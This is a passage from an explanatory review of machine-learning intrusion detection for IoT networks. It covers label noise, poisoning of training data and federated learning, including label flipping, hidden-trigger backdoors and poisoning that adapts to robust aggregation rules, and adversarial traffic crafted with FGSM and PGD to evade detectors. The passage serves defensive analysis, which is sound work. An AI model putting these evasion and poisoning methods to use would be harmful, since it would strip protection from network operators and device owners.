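Finding T is the hard part. One approach uses anchor points, which are examples whose true class is practically certain. If an engineer has 200 flows that are definitely port scans and the script marked 40 of them as normal, the entry in T for port scans labeled normal is 0.2. Other methods require the engineer to know the class frequencies or noise rates in advance. Still others assume that the classes have patterns that don't overlap, which is a poor assumption when attackers try to look like ordinary traffic.

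A wrong estimate of the error rate can make the corrected model miss real attacks. Suppose 3% of the flows in a group are real attacks, and the script marks 7.7% of the group as attacks. If the engineer believes the error rate is 10%, errors alone would account for more than 7.7%, so the corrected model gives the whole group an attack probability of zero.

Using a single matrix also means assuming that every flow in a class has the same chance of a wrong label. The rule about 20 addresses violates this assumption because it always mislabels the slow search and never the fast one. T can vary with the example, but it is then harder to estimate.

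### Co-teaching

Co-teaching tries to leave out mislabelled examples during training, without using the matrix. Neural networks tend to fit common patterns first and memorise odd examples later, so the method uses a high loss early in training as a hint that a label is wrong.

Two networks start from different random weights and receive the same batch of flows. Each selects the flows on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. The selection is the whole batch at first, then gradually shrinks until it leaves out the expected share of wrong labels, say 5%. A network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its own mistakes, whereas a partner with different starting weights may reject examples that the first wrongly accepted.

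When attacks are rare, this procedure can discard the real ones. In the 10,000 flows, an average batch of 100 contains about six flows marked as attacks, of which one is real. Early in training, both networks have learned mainly to label traffic as normal, so all six have high losses. If those losses are about equal and the procedure drops five flows, the real attack has a one in six chance of being kept. Over many batches, the networks might still learn to recognize real attacks, because these resemble each other, but only if there are enough of them.

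Consistent mistakes are a separate problem. If the script labels every firmware update as an attack, both networks learn that simple pattern quickly, so the mislabeled updates have low losses.

### Filtering, relabelling and human checks

Filtering removes suspicious examples from the training data. Many methods use the behaviour of a trained model to compute a trust score for each example, then split the data at a threshold. George and colleagues count an example as mislabelled if the true probability of its label, given its features, is below a value τ. Suppose 1% of the flows that look like the slow camera search are attacks and the rest are innocent. If τ is 5%, a correct "attack" label on one of these flows counts as an error.

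That definition suits someone who wants the best average accuracy, but the paper concedes that it may not suit work on under-represented cases, which intrusion detection often involves. A label that disagrees with nearly all of many similar examples is probably wrong. But when there are only a few examples, as with every new attack at first, and their labels disagree, the data can't show whether one of them is an error or a rare and useful exception.

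Relabelling keeps the flow and changes its label. Belgoumri and colleagues report a common complaint that cleaning methods delete examples instead of correcting them, which is a problem when data are scarce. But mistakenly relabelling a good example adds an error to the data, whereas deleting it only loses the example. Zhao and colleagues prefer filtering out suspect examples, citing work by Jiang and colleagues in which filtering clearly outperformed correction when the true error rate was unknown.

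A person can check the doubtful cases. Zhao's literature review describes a system for IoT traffic by Abrishami and colleagues that uses decision trees to group similar flows, flags labels that are in the minority within their group, and has people verify the uncertain ones. This saves effort, but it again flags whatever is rare.

Checking every label takes a lot of analyst time. At five minutes a flow, an analyst could review the 590 flows marked as attacks in about 49 hours and remove most of the 495 errors. Finding the 5 attacks among the 9,410 flows marked normal would take about 784 hours. Crowdsourcing, the usual way to label photographs cheaply, doesn't work when even experts are unsure of the right label.

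### Learning a new attack from ten examples

Zhao and colleagues built their detector, NAFN, for the case where label noise does the most damage. NAFN first trains on normal traffic and common attacks, then must learn each new attack from 5 to 10 labelled flows without forgetting the old ones. A neural network turns the first 20 packets of a flow, with six features per packet, into a list of 320 numbers called an embedding. When new attacks arrive, a fresh copy of the network trains on stored examples of the old classes, guided by the previous version. A simple classifier then uses the embeddings to classify flows.

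With ten flows per new attack and the default settings, the cleaning works like this:

1. Average the ten embeddings to get a prototype of the class.
2. Recompute the prototype from the five flows most similar to it, and repeat.
3. Score each flow by its similarity to its own prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype.
4. Discard the five flows with the lowest scores.
5. Generate five synthetic embeddings from a normal distribution that matches the remaining flows, adjusted with statistics from the old classes.

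The researchers tested NAFN on three datasets, treating the three rarest attacks in each as new and giving up to 50% of their flows wrong labels. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which simulates a company network, when half the labels were wrong, the F1 score on new attacks fell to 35.3% without cleaning but was 87.0% with it. The paper's headline gain of 52% is this difference in percentage points.

The results on connected devices were weaker. The table gives the F1 score on new attacks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each flow to the class of the closest example. (The last column comes from a separate comparison that appears to use the same 50% noise.)

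| Dataset | Clean labels | 50% wrong labels, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, company network | 93.4% | 87.0% |
| Edge-IIoT, industrial devices | 82.2% | 65.9% |
| IoT-NID, smart home | 86.1% | 60.5% |

When all the labels were correct, cleaning that discarded half of the data lowered the F1 score on new attacks by up to about 20%, though the score over all classes typically fell by only 1% to 5%. NAFN worked best when the share it discarded was close to the true noise rate, which an operator wouldn't know. It also can't detect whether any labels are wrong, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

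Cleaning the data with two general-purpose outlier detectors often gave worse results than not cleaning it, which fits the earlier warning about treating unusual values as wrong ones. The synthetic embeddings made a large difference only to logistic regression. On the company network, they raised its score on new attacks from 32.7% to 82.7%, while nearest-neighbour stayed at 87.0%. Two standard ways of generating synthetic examples did about as well as NAFN's own.

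Moving NAFN between networks was harder. The researchers measured how well it separated attacks from normal traffic at false-alarm rates up to 1%, on a scale where 50% is chance. The nearest-neighbour version was trained on the smart-home network, then learned new attacks from the company network with half the labels wrong. It scored 96.7% on those attacks, up from 84.0% without cleaning. In the opposite direction, it scored only 63.5%, and 56.5% on smart-home attacks it had never trained on.

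The injected errors are also easier to remove than many natural ones. They are random swaps among the three new attacks, so when half the labels are wrong, a class of ten flows contains on average five correct flows and two or three from each of the other attacks. The correct flows are still the largest group, so averaging can find them. A script that always confuses the same two attacks could put five flows of each under one name, with neither in the majority. Zhao and colleagues blame label noise on heuristic rules and automated scripts, which are likely to make consistent mistakes.

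The experiment also never gave normal flows an attack label or attack flows a normal one. If the names of two attacks are swapped, the detector may still raise an alarm, but under the wrong name. Mistaking normal traffic for an attack leads to the 495-flow problem, which the experiment did not test. The test sets had 40 flows of each class, so the scores also don't show how many alarms would be false on a network where attacks are rare.

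### When errors fall on some devices more than others

Label errors can be concentrated in one device even when the overall noise rate is low. Suppose 198 of the 9,900 normal flows come from a glucose monitor, and a labelling rule marks half of them as attacks. Only 1% of all normal flows are then mislabelled, but 50% of the monitor's are, so a detector trained on these labels is more likely to raise false alarms for the monitor's owner.

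Belgoumri and colleagues cite a study by Barry and colleagues in which fairness declined as label noise increased. This happened with deep neural networks and support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary), but not with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. The study used images, so it supports a general concern about label noise but is weaker evidence about network traffic.

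Cleaning could make the imbalance worse. In federated learning, some methods compare each device's model with a benchmark and give less weight to those that perform poorly. A home with rare equipment and correct labels can look like a home with bad labels. If its model is given less weight, the shared model learns even less about that equipment.

Two studies in the same survey found benefits from noise in federated training. Zeng and colleagues, who studied transmission noise rather than wrong labels, got better results by favouring devices with noisy communication channels than by choosing devices at random, apparently because the noise made the data more varied. Jafarigol and Trafalis deliberately added wrong labels and reported better generalisation, stability and privacy. But they used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with ten equally common classes, so random errors couldn't swamp a rare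 class the way 495 normal flows swamped 95 attacks.

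## Poisoned training data and compromised devices

An attacker can deliberately mislabel chosen flows. Suppose a training set of 10,000 flows contains 100 that look like the hijacked camera's search, all correctly labelled as attacks. If the attacker relabels 40 of them as normal, a model that matches the labels gives such flows an attack probability of 60%, and an alarm set at 50% still sounds. If the attacker relabels 60, the probability falls to 40% and the alarm does not sound. Those 60 changes affect only 0.6% of the labels, so a model can miss a specific attack even when few labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

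### What a poisoner changes

| Poisoning | What changes | What the attacker must control | What the trained model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The class of some examples | The labels, perhaps through the labelling script | Misses the relabelled attacks, or raises false alarms |
| Injected outliers | Extreme values or fabricated rows enter the data | A device or data feed that supplies training data | Becomes less accurate, often across many classes |
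| Imitation of normal features | Attack examples take on the values of normal traffic | The features of some attack examples | Separates attacks from normal traffic less well |
| Hidden trigger | Some examples gain a rare pattern and the class the attacker wants | A few examples and usually their labels, or a device's model update | Works normally until the pattern appears |

Outliers can distort the data before training starts. Engineers often rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the largest number of addresses in the data is 120, the healthy camera's 2 becomes about 0.02 and the hijacked camera's 120 becomes 1. One fabricated row with 12,000 addresses shrinks those values to about 0.0002 and 0.01, so a model that multiplies features by weights has difficulty separating the two cameras. A decision tree is affected much less, because it splits the data at a cut-off and rescaling doesn't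 change the order of the values.

When an attack imitates normal behavior, its rows in the data look ordinary. A few rows that combine a healthy camera's values with an attack label will have little effect on the model, but many may cause it to raise alarms for healthy cameras.

Hidden triggers, also called backdoors, are the hardest kind of poisoning to find by testing. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* describes an attacker who wants the model to assign inputs with the trigger to a chosen class and work normally on everything else. A poisoned detector might label any attack as benign if its traffic flow has a rare combination of feature values. A test on a million ordinary flows would miss the backdoor if none of them had that combination.

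*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) also describes triggers that occur naturally, such as stripes behind a car in a photograph. For a detector, the trigger could be a network traffic pattern typical of one manufacturer's cameras, in which case everyone who owns one of those cameras would lose protection.

### Four kinds of model on poisoned data

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues retrained four kinds of model on poisoned versions of the CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT datasets. The models were a random forest, gradient boosting, a deep neural network and logistic regression, which has the same form as the two-feature detector. The researchers poisoned the data with label flipping, imitation and two kinds of outlier, but did not test hidden triggers.

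| Poisoning | Logistic regression and neural network | Random forest and gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The largest losses, with accuracy down by up to 40% | Smaller but notable losses |
| Injected extreme values | Clear losses of precision and recall on CICIoT2023 | High scores on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT |
| Imitation | Sharp losses on CICIoT2023, little change elsewhere | More resilient |
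| Fabricated outliers | Moderate losses for logistic regression on CICIoT2023; neural network mostly stable | Mostly stable |

The 40% figure is hard to interpret because the paper's text gives no contamination rates. A 40% loss would be alarming if an attacker had changed 1% of the labels, but unsurprising if half had been changed. It is also unclear from the text whether 40% means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

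The paper also does not state whether the test rows kept their true labels. If the researchers flipped 40% of all labels before setting the test rows aside, even a perfect detector would score only 60%. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the size of the losses, and it fits how decision trees handle extreme values.

Accuracy can also hide a successful attack, as the random forest's scores on clean CICIoT2023 data (99.29% accuracy but 74.24% F1) suggest. The dataset has 33 kinds of attack plus normal traffic, and some classes are much larger than others. If F1 is the plain average over all 34 classes, which the paper doesn't specify, a detector that recognised 25 classes perfectly and never recognised the other nine would have an F1 of about 74%. If those nine classes made up 0.7% of the rows, its accuracy would still be 99.3%. An attacker could therefore hide one rare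 attack completely and barely change the accuracy.

### One round of federated learning

An attacker who can't reach a company's training data may still be able to hijack a device that takes part in federated learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, set out one round roughly as follows:

1. The server picks some devices and sends them the current model, G.
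2. Each device starts from G and trains on its own data for a few steps, W ← W − η∇L(W), where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η the size of the step.
3. Device i sends back only its update, Δᵢ = Wᵢ − G.
4. The server computes the new model, G + Σ wᵢΔᵢ, where wᵢ is usually the device's share of the data.

A hijacked device can interfere at step 2 or step 3. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the device's data and lets the device train as usual, from model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning is more powerful because the update doesn't have to be one that real training could produce, but it requires deeper access to the device.

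Suppose cameras in five homes train a shared detector with equal amounts of data. An update contains one number for every parameter of the model, and for one parameter the cameras send 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and, from a hijacked camera, 5.0. The mean is 1.084, about ten times what any honest camera sent. Several other rules limit the damage:

- The median is the middle value, 0.11.
- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.11.
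- Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.2, the hostile 5.0 becomes 0.2 and the mean is 0.124.

Krum, another common rule, compares whole updates. If the server is set to tolerate f hostile devices among n, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. Here n is 5 and f is 1, so each total covers two neighbours. The updates 0.10 and 0.11 tie with a total of 0.0002, while the hostile update has a total of about 48. Multi-Krum keeps several updates with low totals and averages them.

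These rules generally need most devices to be honest. If three of the five cameras sent 5.0, the median would be 5.0. *FedNIA* (2025), another defence, also assumes that fewer than half the devices are malicious.

Reputation methods use a device's record as well as its latest update. The server scores each device by how well its past updates agreed with those of other devices or performed on trusted data, then weights its latest update by that score. If the hijacked camera's score has fallen to 0.02 while the others have 1, the weighted average is 0.129. But a new device has no record, and an attacker can send good updates until its score is high, then send poisoned ones.

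### Tests with hostile devices

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) tested an intrusion detector that three networks trained together, one of them hostile. They used CICIDS2017, a dataset of general network traffic rather than IoT traffic. Each network trained a random forest of 100 trees, and the server combined all 300 into a shared detector that classified traffic by vote. When 60% of the hostile network's labels were flipped, the shared detector's accuracy stayed at 99.96%, the same as without an attack, while the accuracy of the hostile network's own model fell to 84.33%.

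Voting explains the stability. Even if all 100 poisoned trees voted "normal" on an attack, at least 51 of the 200 clean trees would also have to vote "normal" to give it a majority. The researchers expect ordinary averaging to do worse but haven't tested it, and their results come from a single simulation.

The 84% accuracy is also puzzling. The paper describes flipping labels at random in both classes, and flipping 60% of them should make a well-fitted model misclassify most flows. The figure would make more sense if the attacker had flipped mainly attack labels. Attacks make up about a fifth of the dataset, so a model that missed nearly all of them would still be about 80% accurate.

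Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server test each network's model on shared, trusted data and investigate any that score poorly. The attacker's model still scored 99.82% at a 20% flipping rate, so the check would catch only heavy poisoning. They also cite a trust-score defence that raised a poisoned detector's accuracy from 84.3% to 97.1% on the same dataset, though it assumed that all participants had similar data.

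*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports a larger improvement for IoT intrusion detection. Under untargeted attacks at a 50% attack rate, the undefended baseline had an overall accuracy of 76.1% and an F1 score of 0.62, while the proposed defence had 99.1% and 0.96. These figures come from the system's own developers.

For a comparison of the standard rules, the best evidence here is from photographs. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, trained an image classifier on ten simulated devices with uneven data, three of them hostile. FedTether is his own rule, which reduces the weight of an update only when it is a clear outlier. The figures are final accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%:

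| Rule | Small, hard-to-detect changes | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Against small changes, the median and Multi-Krum were much worse than no defence. Dropping too few values would explain why the trimmed mean collapsed under noise, but the paper doesn't state how many its version dropped. For example, if two of the five cameras send 5.0 and the server drops one value at each end, one 5.0 remains and the average is 1.74. FedTether remained effective in all three columns, though none of the attackers worked together or adapted to it.

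### When the unusual device is honest

Now suppose the fifth camera sends a genuine value of 0.60 instead of the attacker's 5.0, perhaps because it is in a home with rare medical equipment, where normal traffic looks different. The mean is 0.204, but the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.11, as they were with the attacker, and Krum still picks 0.10 or 0.11. The rules that protected the detector now prevent it from learning from this home's unusual traffic, so it may raise false alarms there or miss attacks.

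*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods can filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Robust methods can also reduce overall accuracy. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues report accuracies of 86.6% for plain averaging, 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum, which keeps a single device's update and discards the rest.

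*FedPCA* (2025) found that rare data and wrong labels both raise a device's loss. Using losses instead of distances therefore doesn't remove the conflict between fairness and robustness. A fairness method gives high-loss devices more weight, which also increases the influence of wrong labels, while a robust method reduces the influence of rare data.

FedTether is meant to preserve the influence of honest outliers, but it would cut this camera's weight. It measures each update's squared distance from the median and compares that with the typical distance. The rule starts to cut weights at a score of 3, and the other four cameras agree so closely that 0.60 scores about 1,600. FedTether would work better if the honest cameras varied widely, as they did in Al-Masri's tests. Norm-bounding keeps a little of the unusual camera's influence, with a result of 0.124, but it gives the attacker exactly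 the same influence.

Clustering is a more promising remedy. The server groups devices with similar updates and trains a model for each group, so homes with the same rare equipment can benefit from each other's data. (*EnCAgg* (2026) uses clustering as a defence against poisoning.) However, an attacker can gain a majority more easily in a small group, needing only three devices in a group of five compared with 501 among 1,000. Clustering also doesn't help a home with unique equipment, because there are no similar homes to group it with.

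With personal models, the server doesn't need to trust the unusual device. Each home continues training the shared model on its own data, so the fifth camera could move from 0.11 towards 0.60 by itself. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) suggests this might ease the tension between fairness, robustness and privacy. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this extra training can't repair a badly corrupted shared model, so the server still needs a robust rule. Personal models are also harder to train for intrusion detection, because a single home rarely has labelled attacks to train on and its thermostat may be unable to train anything.

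Privacy measures can also make it harder to defend against poisoning. Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the updates, so the server often can't compute a median or run Krum, as the *Field Guide* notes.

An attacker can also make a model unfair deliberately. *Fairis* (2026) describes fairness poisoning, in which the attacker sends updates that keep overall accuracy close to normal but make the model worse for some groups. Distance-based rules miss these updates because they aren't outliers. The proposed defence weights updates by a direct measure of fairness, so the operator must decide in advance which groups to compare.

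### Attacks that adapt to the rule

An attacker who knows about the median won't send 5.0. In an attack called Little Is Enough, the hostile device estimates the average and spread of honest updates and sends the average plus a small multiple of the spread. The four honest cameras have an average of 0.105 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so it might send 0.116. An outlier filter probably wouldn't remove that value, since it is lower than one of the honest ones. One such change does little, but the attacker can make one for every parameter in every round. The attack is easier when homes have very different traffic, because a wider spread of honest updates lets the attacker make larger changes without being detected.

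Other attacks are tailored to a particular rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe one that picks a harmful direction and searches for the largest step in that direction that the server's rule will still accept. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* that recent rules based on clipping and filtering, which had withstood earlier attacks, are also vulnerable to carefully designed ones.

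Attackers can also plan across training rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong argue in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because the direction of their malicious updates changed from one round to the next. Their attack keeps the direction consistent and needs no information about honest devices. According to the paper's supplement, some of their experiments assume one fake device for every five genuine ones.

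### How many hostile devices are realistic?

Researchers commonly assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of devices, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider implausible for large deployments. Google's Gboard keyboard has roughly one billion installations, so a quarter of them would be 250 million phones. Buying that many cheap physical devices at about $25 each would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could rent or build a botnet instead, but would have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app, and could probably earn more from stolen passwords or bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put realistic shares at no more than 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

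With plain averaging at these shares, data poisoning reduced accuracy on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning reduced it to 73.4%. The paper calls federated learning highly robust on this evidence, which is generous given that one device in 10,000 caused the ten-point loss. The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings even when 1% of devices were hostile, and norm-bounding protected about as well as more elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each device can contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

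Chen and colleagues argue for a range of 1% to 10%, with the server choosing devices at random. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 devices each round, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four chosen. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance of one particular device being chosen five times in a row. An attacker with ten devices would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one chosen in any given round, and about a 13% chance of doing so five rounds in a row.

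Their experiments tested hidden-trigger attacks against plain averaging, using images, text and tables. Attacks that had looked almost universally successful under ideal conditions became erratic. On a dataset of shopping records, one trigger attack worked only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still succeeded on images and text. Chen's team found a robust aggregation rule listed for only 3 of 14 federated-learning platforms, so plain averaging is reasonable to test.

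Other researchers have responded by designing attacks for smaller shares of hostile devices. In additional tests with 10% hostile devices, the method in *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) improved existing attacks in 23 of 24 cases. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the limits that Shejwalkar's team proposed.

None of these estimates comes from counting compromised devices in a real federation, and the Gboard argument may not carry over to the IoT. It assumes phones that have security checks and regular maintenance, but Al-Masri describes IoT devices as cheap, physically accessible and rarely patched. If all the cameras in a federation run the same firmware, one flaw could expose most of them at once. The argument also depends on the operator being able to keep out Sybil attacks, in which one attacker registers many fake devices. *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet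 of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2023) treats Sybil attacks as a separate class of threat, and they can take much less effort than breaking into real cameras.

The size of the federation also matters. When three companies train a detector together, one hostile member is a third of the total. Shejwalkar's team considers model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but less so for three small firms that haven't updated their cameras since installing them.

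## Network traffic altered to evade a detector

Poisoning requires access to the training data or to a device that takes part in training. An attacker with neither can instead change the traffic the model examines. In the two-feature example, the hijacked camera did this by slowing its search, and the formula was short enough for the attacker to plan the change by hand. For a neural network with 30 features, an attacker needs a systematic way to find a change that works.

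### The search for a small change

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, write the attacker's problem as a constrained search (NIDS stands for network intrusion detection system):

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the flow's row of features, f is the trained model and y is the correct label, "attack". The attacker chooses δ, the change to each feature, and x + δ is the adversarial example. L is the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label, and ε limits the size of δ.

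Some researchers measure that size, ‖δ‖, as the straight-line distance between the old and new rows, and others count how many features changed. A common measure is the largest change to any single feature, so ε = 0.1 lets every feature change by up to 0.1. A single limit makes little sense for both bytes and seconds, so researchers rescale the features first. If they divide each feature by its standard deviation, 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation.

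Suppose a detector computes

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + b,

where b is a constant, and raises an alarm when s is above zero. An attack flow has a score of 0.3. If the attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ by d and raises x₂ by d, the score falls by 2d + d + 0.5d = 3.5d. Since 0.3/3.5 is 0.0857, changing all three features by 0.086 removes the alarm. If the attacker can change only x₃, it has to fall by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, seven times as far. With a limit of 0.1, the first attacker succeeds and the second fails, so a claim about robustness has to state which features the attacker controls as well as how far they can move.

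A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but at any given input it does have a slope for each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses these slopes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The new input is x′, and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per feature, which is how quickly the loss rises as that feature increases. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the three-feature detector, the signs are −1, +1 and −1, which gives the solution worked out above.

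One step is enough there because the slopes of a linear detector are the same everywhere. In a deep network they vary, and the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here xₜ is the altered flow after t steps and α is the step size. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used 40 steps with α = ε/4 in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. A feature can reach its limit in four such steps, so the remaining steps mainly allow it to reverse direction.

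### Random noise is a weak test

Testing a detector with random noise gives little evidence of how well it withstands deliberate changes to its inputs. Suppose a linear detector has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and gives an attack flow a score of 0.3. Moving each feature up or down at random by 0.05 typically changes the score by about 0.05, but an attacker who lowers every feature by 0.05 reduces it by 0.5, to −0.2.

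If the attacker chooses the directions, all the changes add up and the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which removes the alarm. If coin tosses choose the directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 (one standard deviation). Random changes would remove the alarm only if at least 80 of the 100 went in the harmful direction, and the probability of that is below one in a billion. The engineer could therefore run a million tests with random noise and see no failures, even though the attacker's change would work on the first try.

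With n equal weights, the worst-case change moves the score √n times as far as typical noise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the ratio is nearly 390. It is about 5.5 for 30 equally weighted traffic features, and only 1.5 for the three-feature detector, whose weights are unequal. Real models are not linear, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but they may partly explain why tiny changes work so well on images. A detector that withstands every change of up to 0.05 per feature also withstands random noise within that limit.

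### What traffic does not allow

Someone who alters a photograph can change any pixel without touching the others. A flow's features are summaries of the same packets, so they depend on one another. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort 13 common features by how much an attacker can do about them:

| Attacker's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration; packets sent; bytes sent |
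| Indirect, through the features above | Total packets; total bytes; three packet rates |
| None | Packets and bytes in reply; protocol; port numbers |

Suppose a camera sends ten packets in 2 seconds, or 5 per second. If it spreads them over 2.5 seconds, the rate falls to 4. A researcher who edits the table can change the duration and leave the rate at 5, but no set of packets would produce that row. The "none" group is also a simplification, because a camera changes its reply traffic when it contacts machines that are certain to answer.

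Protocols also restrict how traffic can be altered. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a packet's header is between 20 and 60 bytes long and can grow only in steps of 4 bytes. A gradient method could produce a length that no real header can have, such as 41.3 bytes.

The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. A flood that slows down enough to look normal may no longer overwhelm its target, while some denial-of-service attacks work by sending incomplete requests slowly and would fail if they sped up. Even when evasion succeeds, it can make an attack take much longer. At 120 addresses a minute, the hijacked camera can search 100,000 addresses in about 14 hours, but at 10 a minute it needs about a week.

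These restrictions make ε a poor measure of what an attacker can do to traffic. In image research, ε limits the change so that a person won't notice it. Nobody compares a malicious flow with the original, so You et al. consider similarity largely irrelevant for malicious traffic. An attacker can double a flow's length if the attack still works, although a limit of 0.1 might forbid it. The same limit permits small changes to reply traffic or headers that the attacker can't make. A test with a fixed ε can therefore overestimate the danger from some changes and underestimate it from others.

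Changes to a table of features are therefore much weaker evidence than changes to packets. To turn an altered row into an attack, someone has to construct packets that produce it and send them across a network that may delay or drop some. The defender's software must then calculate the same features from the packets that arrive. Vitorino and colleagues' work on public datasets showed that the choice of this software can make a large difference. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) presents an attack and discusses tools for replaying altered recordings, but leaves experiments on real networks to future work.

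### What the attacker has to know

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, since they need the model's parameters to compute the slopes. An attacker without them could estimate the slopes by sending the detector slightly different flows and comparing its scores. With 30 features, this takes 31 queries per step (one for the current flow and one for each feature), or 1,240 for 40 steps.

Few attackers would get that many answers from a detector. A detector on a home router doesn't send its score to a hijacked camera, and the attacker may learn only that the camera has lost its connection. Each query is also suspicious traffic that could raise the alarm the attacker wants to avoid. For these reasons, Ennaji and colleagues rate the real-world feasibility of query-based methods as low.

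The other black-box method, using a substitute model, needs no queries to the target, but the substitute must resemble the defender's model closely enough for the adversarial examples to transfer. An attacker may be able to train such a substitute on traffic from a similar network, though differences between the two networks would usually weaken the attack.

### White-box attacks on a feature table

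Raj and colleagues tested three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows that covers normal traffic and 11 kinds of attack. One detector is a deep network that they call convolutional, although its six layers are fully connected. Another is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, and the last is a random forest. The attack on the two networks was white-box. A forest has no useful gradient, because a small change either crosses a cut-off or does nothing, so the researchers gave it the flows that they had altered to fool the first network. The attacks on the forest therefore used no queries to it. The table shows accuracy over all classes:

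| Attack | "Convolutional" network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest had the best score on clean data, but its score fell by 73 percentage points under the smallest change. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the forest's sharp cut-offs, which a tiny change in the input can cross, and recommend the convolutional design for systems that face adversaries.

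The accuracies don't measure how many attacks evaded the detector, so an accuracy of 49.5% doesn't mean that half of them got through. The researchers altered every flow in the test set, including the normal ones, but an intruder has no obvious reason to make normal traffic look like an attack. A port scan that the model mistakes for a flood also counts as an error, even though it would still raise an alarm.

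Under the weakest FGSM attack, the forest may have labelled almost all traffic as normal. Its accuracy was 26.8%, and its F1 score, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, was 0.116. Normal flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that called everything normal would score 26.9% and 0.114. This explanation doesn't quite fit the researchers' own account, in which the forest also became bad at recognising normal traffic.

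The choice of features could also explain the collapse. The models' inputs included each flow's ID and timestamp. In a laboratory dataset, where researchers run one attack at a time, the timestamp can reveal the label. A forest that learned "flows between 14:00 and 14:30 are port scans" would score almost perfectly on clean data and fail when the timestamps changed. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 would shift them by about 14 minutes. An intruder can't alter the defender's clock, so if this is what happened, the result is weak evidence about forests in general. Testing the forest again without the ID and timestamp columns would show whether they caused the collapse.

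Raj and colleagues call their changes modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make, but concede that the altered flows would correspond to broken packets. Their experiment compares how sensitive three models are to changes in a table, but it can't show how often a working attack would escape them.

### Attacks limited to what a sender controls

Debicha and colleagues studied a harder task for the attacker, who knows neither the model nor its training data and never queries the model. They split two IoT datasets, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, into halves. The defender trained the model on one half and the attacker trained a substitute on the other. The attacker then changed only the duration, packets sent and bytes sent of malicious flows, moving them towards the average normal flow until the substitute classified them as normal.

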